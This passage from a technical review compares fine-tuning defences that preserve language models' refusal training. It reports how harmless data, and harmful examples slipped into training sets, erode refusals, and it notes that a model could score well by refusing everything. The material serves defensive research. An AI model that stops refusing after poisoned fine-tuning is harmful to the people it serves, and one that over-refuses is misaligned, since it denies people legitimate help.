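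The positions were therefore still present in the features, but in a different form. Suppose a network stores an object's position in feature 1 for ordinary scenes and in feature 2 for altered ones. A later layer that learned to read only feature 1 will fail in altered scenes, even though the network still has the information. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that the features are misaligned more than they are missing information.

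This mismatch may not be what caused the forgetting. For gripper position, the transferred probe did worst of the three in 96.6% of all combinations of task and training stage. That share is too large to come only from forgotten tasks, so the mismatch must also have been present for many tasks the policy had just learned. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model and one random seed. No experiment realigned the features to see whether performance returned.

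In the study, limiting the form of a weight update also did not prevent large changes in what that part of the network computed. Training could adjust every weight in the vision encoder but could make only low-rank changes to the main weights of the language model and the module that produces movements. Yet the vision encoder's features drifted only slightly more in altered scenes than in the original ones. The movement module showed the largest difference between the two kinds of scene, although its measurements were noisy.

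If the useful information survives, moving the weights partway back might make it readable again. Ruiz and colleagues did not try this. Yadav and colleagues merged a real robot's weights after each new task, and their policy succeeded more often in altered scenes than one that relied on replaying old data. This result is consistent with the idea, but without probes they could not tell whether merging had realigned the features.

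## Can projection protect safety training during fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning can also weaken a chat model's refusal of harmful requests, even when the training data is harmless. Developers usually train these refusals into the model after pre-training it on text, when they teach it to follow instructions. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 ordinary instructions with answers. The share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse rose from 3% to 87%. The effect varies between models. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same data raised the share by only about three percentage points at a suitable learning rate.

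Several methods try to prevent this by using the safety training itself as a reference. Let W0 be one weight matrix of the chat model and W_base the same matrix in the base model. The difference

S = W0 − W_base

is the update that turned the base model into the chat model. It resembles a robustness vector, but the property it should carry is refusal rather than accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. Anyone can compute S when a developer publishes both models, as Meta did for Llama 2.

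### Safe LoRA

Safe LoRA edits a model after fine-tuning, one matrix at a time:

1. Build the matrix P_S = S(SᵀS)⁻¹Sᵀ, which projects onto the output directions that S affects.
2. Apply it to the fine-tuning update to get P_SΔW.
3. Measure the cosine similarity between ΔW and P_SΔW.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold, replace ΔW with P_SΔW. Otherwise, leave the update alone.

Safe LoRA keeps only the part of the fine-tuning update that lies along the output directions that safety training changed, whereas SPACE removes the part that acts on the input directions that W0 amplifies most. The two methods do not contradict each other, because one selects output directions to keep and the other selects input directions to protect.

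However, if S is square and has full rank, the factors in the formula for P_S cancel and P_S is the identity matrix, so every update counts as fully aligned. Hsu and colleagues edited square matrices in Llama-2-7B, yet they report that the exact formula greatly reduced harmful answers, so S must have lacked full rank or rounding errors must have affected the inverse.

Safe LoRA's main experiments use a faster substitute, K = SSᵀ/‖S‖, which multiplies each output direction of S by σ²/‖S‖, where σ is that direction's singular value. K is not a projection, because applying it twice gives a different result from applying it once. Suppose S has the rows (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.1), and ΔW has the rows (0.6, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.4), as in the earlier example. Then P_S leaves ΔW unchanged, but K multiplies its first row by 0.39 and its second by 0.02. The result is only 30% as long as ΔW. Its cosine similarity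 with ΔW is 0.81, so a threshold of 0.35 would leave this matrix unedited. But where Safe LoRA does edit a matrix, some of the benefit could come from shrinking the update, as WiSE-FT does with a small α.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 examples of dialogue summarisation mixed with 100 harmful examples. They scored the summaries by word overlap with a reference summary, and GPT-4 rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

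| Model | Summary score (%) | Harmfulness | Requests not refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, before fine-tuning | 34.00 | 1.06 | 3.03 |
| After plain LoRA | 50.66 | 2.63 | 45.45 |
| After Safe LoRA | 49.79 | 1.30 | 8.79 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before fine-tuning | 28.66 | 1.10 | 6.36 |
| After plain LoRA | 49.37 | 1.65 | 20.61 |
| After Safe LoRA | 49.04 | 1.27 | 10.30 |

Safe LoRA removed most of the damage while lowering the task score by less than one point. It edited only about 11% of the adapted layers in Llama 2 and 35% in Llama 3, which helps to explain the small drop. Resetting the same layers to W0 would show whether S matters or whether undoing the update there is enough. The main experiments don't include that control.

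After fine-tuning Llama 2 on purely harmful data, Hsu and colleagues edited every adapted layer, and the model's refusals and general chat quality returned almost exactly to their original levels. Simply erasing the update would have done the same. Harmfulness scores were also nearly the same when they computed S using a copy of the chat model trained on harmful examples in place of the base model. Both versions of S may capture safety, or the choice of S may hardly matter when the edit removes most of the update.

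### AsFT

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, apply the same idea during training. They add a penalty on the residual to the task loss:

loss + λ‖(I − P_S)ΔW‖².

The penalty discourages changes outside the safety direction during fine-tuning, whereas Safe LoRA removes them from selected layers afterwards. Yang and colleagues justify the penalty with what they call a narrow safety basin. In their tests, Llama 2 tolerated large changes along S but soon stopped refusing harmful requests when they moved the weights in the direction of a harmful update.

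Like SPACE's aligned component, projection onto S ignores the sign of the change. An update of exactly −S would turn the chat model back into the base model, undoing all its safety training. But −S has no residual, so AsFT would not penalize it, and the exact form of Safe LoRA would keep all of it.

The evidence that harmful updates are orthogonal to S is also weak. Their average cosine similarity with S was 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. But almost any unrelated update, including a useful one, would be nearly orthogonal to S in a space this large. The random baseline is surprisingly high, since two random directions in a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would have a cosine of about 0.0002.

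The penalty's effect therefore depends on how a user computes P_S. If S is one long vector, nearly the whole update is residual, and AsFT behaves much like L2-SP centred on the chat model. If S is a square matrix of full rank, the penalty is zero.

In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples and varied the share that was harmful. Each cell gives the percentage of unsafe answers to harmful requests and then the task accuracy:

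| Harmful share of the data | Plain fine-tuning | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 / 82.9 | 2.4 / 82.9 | 1.6 / 83.0 |
| 10% | 17.6 / 84.3 | 5.6 / 81.2 | 4.0 / 84.3 |
| 20% | 46.8 / 83.8 | 20.0 / 80.0 | 6.0 / 82.8 |

AsFT greatly reduced the harm from poisoned data with little loss in task performance. This is evidence that it protects against someone who slips harmful examples into a training set. Clean data caused almost no harm even without AsFT, so the result is little evidence about whether AsFT prevents accidental damage from harmless data.

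### RESTA

Instead of removing part of the update, RESTA adds a safety vector to the fine-tuned model. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, argue that the difference between a chat model and its base mixes safety with helpfulness, because developers train both together. To separate them, they fine-tuned the chat model on about 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, which weakens its refusals but should leave its other abilities largely intact. If θ_unsafe denotes the resulting weights, the safety vector is

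δ = θ0 − θ_unsafe,

and the repaired model is θ + γδ. The vector δ is the reverse of a task vector for answering harmful questions, so RESTA is an application of negation in task arithmetic. It involves no projection. It also keeps the sign that Safe LoRA and AsFT lose, since adding δ always moves the weights away from the unsafe copy.

Bhardwaj and colleagues assume that fine-tuning both taught the model the task and moved it a distance λ backwards along δ. Setting γ = λ would cancel that movement exactly. Instead of measuring λ, they use γ = 0.5 throughout. In one experiment, refusals kept improving as γ increased, while task performance stayed close to its original level until γ reached 1.

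They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on five harmless datasets: general instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, programming, and mathematics. GPT-4 judged whether the answers to harmful questions were unsafe. These are averages over the five models, in per cent:

| Test | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA + RESTA | Full fine-tuning | Full + RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, CatQA | 2.18 | 33.57 | 13.22 | 22.16 | 4.68 |
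| Unsafe answers, HarmfulQA | 1.53 | 18.21 | 5.85 | 10.60 | 1.54 |
| Task performance | 43.7 | 47.7 | 47.0 | 49.7 | 49.7 |

RESTA reversed most of the damage and lowered task scores by less than one point. CatQA is a favourable test because the questions used to build the safety vector came from it. The vector worked at least as well on HarmfulQA, which covers different topics.

RESTA also restores some safety in other languages, but it leaves a large gap. Bhardwaj and colleagues gave translations of the same CatQA questions to the LoRA models trained on Chinese and English instructions. In Vietnamese, RESTA lowered the share of unsafe answers from 53.6% to 27.4%, compared with 10.2% before fine-tuning. In Chinese, the share fell from 55.1% to 37.8%, compared with 15.3% before fine-tuning. The vector therefore reversed 60% of the increase in unsafe answers in Vietnamese and 44% in Chinese.

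### WSR-Tune

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, use recorded activations to decide what to protect. Their method, WSR-Tune, resembles Fora, which bars an update from acting on the input directions that a protected ability uses most. WSR-Tune is more selective:

1. Run harmful requests paired with refusals through the model, and add up hhᵀ over all tokens at each layer, where h is the layer's input.
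2. Take the eigenvectors of the total as new coordinates for the inputs, and rewrite each weight matrix as WU, where the columns of U are the eigenvectors.
3. For each entry of WU, measure how strongly the loss on the refusals depends on it.
4. Freeze the most important 10% of entries in each matrix and train the rest on the new task.

Suppose the refusal examples mostly produce inputs along (1, 1), and one row of W is (3, 1). In the new coordinates, the row's first entry is (3 + 1)/√2 = 2.83. If training freezes that entry, the row can still change to (3.5, 0.5), but its two weights must add up to 4, so its response to (1, 1) stays the same. Each row can have a different set of frozen directions, so WSR-Tune in effect applies a separate projection to each row of the update.

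Kim and colleagues gave the models further safety training before teaching them mathematics. They then measured how often harmful requests got past the refusals, averaging over direct requests and three kinds of attack. They report no such rates from before the mathematics training, so the comparison is with plain fine-tuning of all the weights:

| Model | Attack success, plain (%) | Attack success, WSR-Tune (%) | Task accuracy, plain (%) | Task accuracy, WSR-Tune (%) |
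|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20.78 | 6.90 | 41.17 | 38.99 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.04 | 1.35 | 45.94 | 49.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.65 | 6.40 | 21.52 | 22.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.28 | 5.62 | 12.12 | 13.70 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.62 | 2.68 | 67.32 | 70.81 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 5.37 | 4.99 | 69.75 | 70.81 |

The task is MATH for the two Llama 3 models and GSM8K for the others. WSR-Tune lowered the attack success rate on all six models and raised task accuracy on five. The large improvements are on Llama 2, and the newer models had less damage to repair. The averages understate the risk from stronger attacks because they include direct requests, which almost never succeeded even after plain fine-tuning. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the most effective attack still succeeded 18% of the time with WSR-Tune, down from 48.5%.

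Full fine-tuning is a poor baseline for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Ordinary LoRA reached 25.30% on MATH, about twice the accuracy of full fine-tuning, with an attack rate of 5.82%. WSR-Tune's attack rate is almost the same, so a user would do better with plain LoRA on this model. Adding WSR-Tune's protection to LoRA lowered the attack rate to 4.18%, but it also lowered MATH accuracy to 24.00%.

The new coordinates may also contribute less than the paper suggests. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, freezing the most important 10% of the original weights gave an attack success rate of 9.17% and GSM8K accuracy of 40.41%. With WSR-Tune, the attack success rate was 2.3 points lower and accuracy was 1.4 points lower. When Kim and colleagues also rotated or reordered the output coordinates, which should make no difference to safety, the attack success rate rose to between 8.2% and 8.4%. Given this variation and the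 use of only one random seed, WSR-Tune's advantage over freezing the original weights is uncertain for this model. The advantage was larger on Llama-2-7B without Meta's chat training, where attacks succeeded 14.67% of the time with WSR-Tune and 33.95% with 10% of the original weights frozen.

### Rival methods on the same task

Kim and colleagues also ran Safe LoRA, AsFT and RESTA, each with attack success first and GSM8K accuracy second, in per cent:

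| Method | Weights trained | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-13B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | All | 20.78 / 41.17 | 10.04 / 45.94 |
| RESTA | All | 10.56 / 36.92 | 10.34 / 44.20 |
| WSR-Tune | All | 6.90 / 38.99 | 1.35 / 49.58 |
| Plain | LoRA | 25.86 / 36.16 | 21.59 / 48.60 |
| Safe LoRA | LoRA | 8.27 / 31.08 | 3.64 / 42.30 |
| AsFT | LoRA | 5.27 / 19.71 | 0.86 / 28.43 |
| WSR-Tune, LoRA version | LoRA | 7.42 / 33.45 | 3.00 / 44.81 |

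The older methods look worse here than in their own papers. Safe LoRA lowered accuracy by five or six points, and RESTA did not help the 13B model. AsFT had the lowest attack rates but apparently prevented the models from learning. With AsFT, accuracy on GSM8K was 19.71%, below the 22.74% that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured for Llama-2-7B-Chat before any fine-tuning, though the test set-ups may differ. AsFT's penalty may have held back nearly the whole update, as L2-SP does.

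Kim and colleagues, who proposed a competing method, chose these settings, which may not suit the older methods. They trained AsFT with six times the AsFT paper's learning rate and used γ = 0.3 for RESTA instead of 0.5. On Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, AsFT reached 71.57% on GSM8K, slightly above plain LoRA, so its penalty does not always prevent learning.

### AlignGuard-LoRA

AlignGuard-LoRA looks for directions that matter to safety by measuring sensitivity. Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, start with the Fisher information matrix,

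F = E[∇L ∇Lᵀ],

where ∇L is the gradient of a loss and E denotes the average over examples. Its leading eigenvectors are the directions in which a small change to the weights affects the loss most. The method projects the LoRA update onto these directions and calls the result the alignment-critical component, ΔW_A. The residual, ΔW_T, is meant to carry the new task.

Training then penalises ΔW_A in proportion to its sensitivity. In the paper's two-dimensional example, F has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, so the penalty on an update (a, b) is 9a² + b². Other terms keep ΔW_T small and discourage overlap between ΔW_A and ΔW_T. AlignGuard-LoRA, like SPACE, therefore most restrains the component inside its chosen subspace, while Safe LoRA and AsFT preserve the component inside theirs.

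Das and colleagues compute F from L, the loss on the new task. This is a weakness because F's leading directions should then be the ones that matter most for that task, not for refusals. They justify using this loss with an experiment in which even small changes along these directions lowered the refusal rate. If that result holds, safety and the task depend on some of the same directions, and the two components don't separate them cleanly. Computing F from examples of refusals would be more direct.

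The refusal tests use DriftCheck, a collection of 5,000 safe and 5,000 unsafe one-line requests. The model is Llama 3, which the paper lists as having seven billion weights. Plain LoRA and full fine-tuning both lowered the refusal rate. Das and colleagues report that AlignGuard-LoRA reduced the loss of alignment by up to 50% and kept average performance on the GLUE language tasks within a few points of full fine-tuning.

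### Does one direction capture safety?

The experiments give little support for treating safety as a single direction. The difference between a chat model and its base includes everything the model learned about conversation, which is why RESTA uses an unsafe copy instead. RESTA's vector is more specific, but its partial success in Vietnamese and Chinese suggests that it misses some of what fine-tuning damaged. Studies reviewed by Kim and colleagues found several safety-related directions, with considerable overlap with the directions used in ordinary tasks.

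WSR-Tune's own measurements show the same overlap. On held-out examples, the protected coordinates accounted for 53% of the squared size of the activations for safety data and 36% for mathematics. With the original coordinates, the figures were 32% and 29%. The new coordinates are more selective for safety data, but freezing them still restricts directions needed for the task.

Some of the protection may not require a safety direction, since DG-Hard restored some of Llama's lost refusals without one. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the chat model's, as in WiSE-FT, would be an even simpler baseline, but none of the main comparisons for Safe LoRA, AsFT, RESTA, WSR-Tune or AlignGuard-LoRA includes it.

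### How refusal is scored

The 87% figure for Alpaca counts every answer that contains no standard refusal phrase. GPT-4 rated the same model's average harmfulness at 2.25 out of 5. Since a refusal scores at least 1, the answers in the 87% averaged at most about 2.4, so many of them were probably vague or of little use for causing harm. Fine-tuning clearly made the model less likely to refuse, but the keyword count makes the danger look greater than the ratings do.

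The scoring method can also change how much a defence appears to help. Kim and colleagues first counted an attack as successful if the answer did not begin with a refusal phrase, then used a language model, WildGuard, to judge the same answers. With WildGuard, WSR-Tune's improvement on Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 13.9 points to 10.2, and the improvement from SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into the training data, fell from 7.2 points to 2.4. Training on stock refusals may teach a model their wording faster than when to refuse.

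A model can also achieve a low attack rate by refusing too much. One that refused every request would score perfectly. Its GSM8K accuracy would collapse, but math problems don't test whether a model refuses harmless questions that merely sound dangerous.

### Was ordinary OOD accuracy measured?

Most of these studies did not test whether the model kept its broader abilities. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy only on the task they had trained, and the main AsFT results are also limited to the trained task. Bhardwaj and colleagues used a benchmark related to each training set. Hsu and colleagues came closer by using MT-Bench, which scores general chat quality out of 10. Training on Alpaca lowered Llama 2's score from 6.31 to 5.06, and Safe LoRA raised it to 5.62. The recovery was partial, and it was measured on only one model.

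Das and colleagues tested AlignGuard-LoRA more widely. It did better than plain LoRA and full fine-tuning on AdvGLUE, a version of GLUE with deliberately altered inputs, which tests adversarial robustness more than robustness to natural shifts. They also measured how much fine-tuning raised the model's loss on text like its pre-training data, and fitted a curve to the results. On scientific papers, the curve's relative error fell from 0.48 to 0.31, which they cite as evidence of better retention. But that error measures how well the curve fits, so a lower value doesn't show that the model forgot less.

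Bao and colleagues tested SPACE on six OOD benchmarks, but none of them measures refusals, so SPACE's effect on safety training is unknown, even for the two instruction-tuned models in their experiments.
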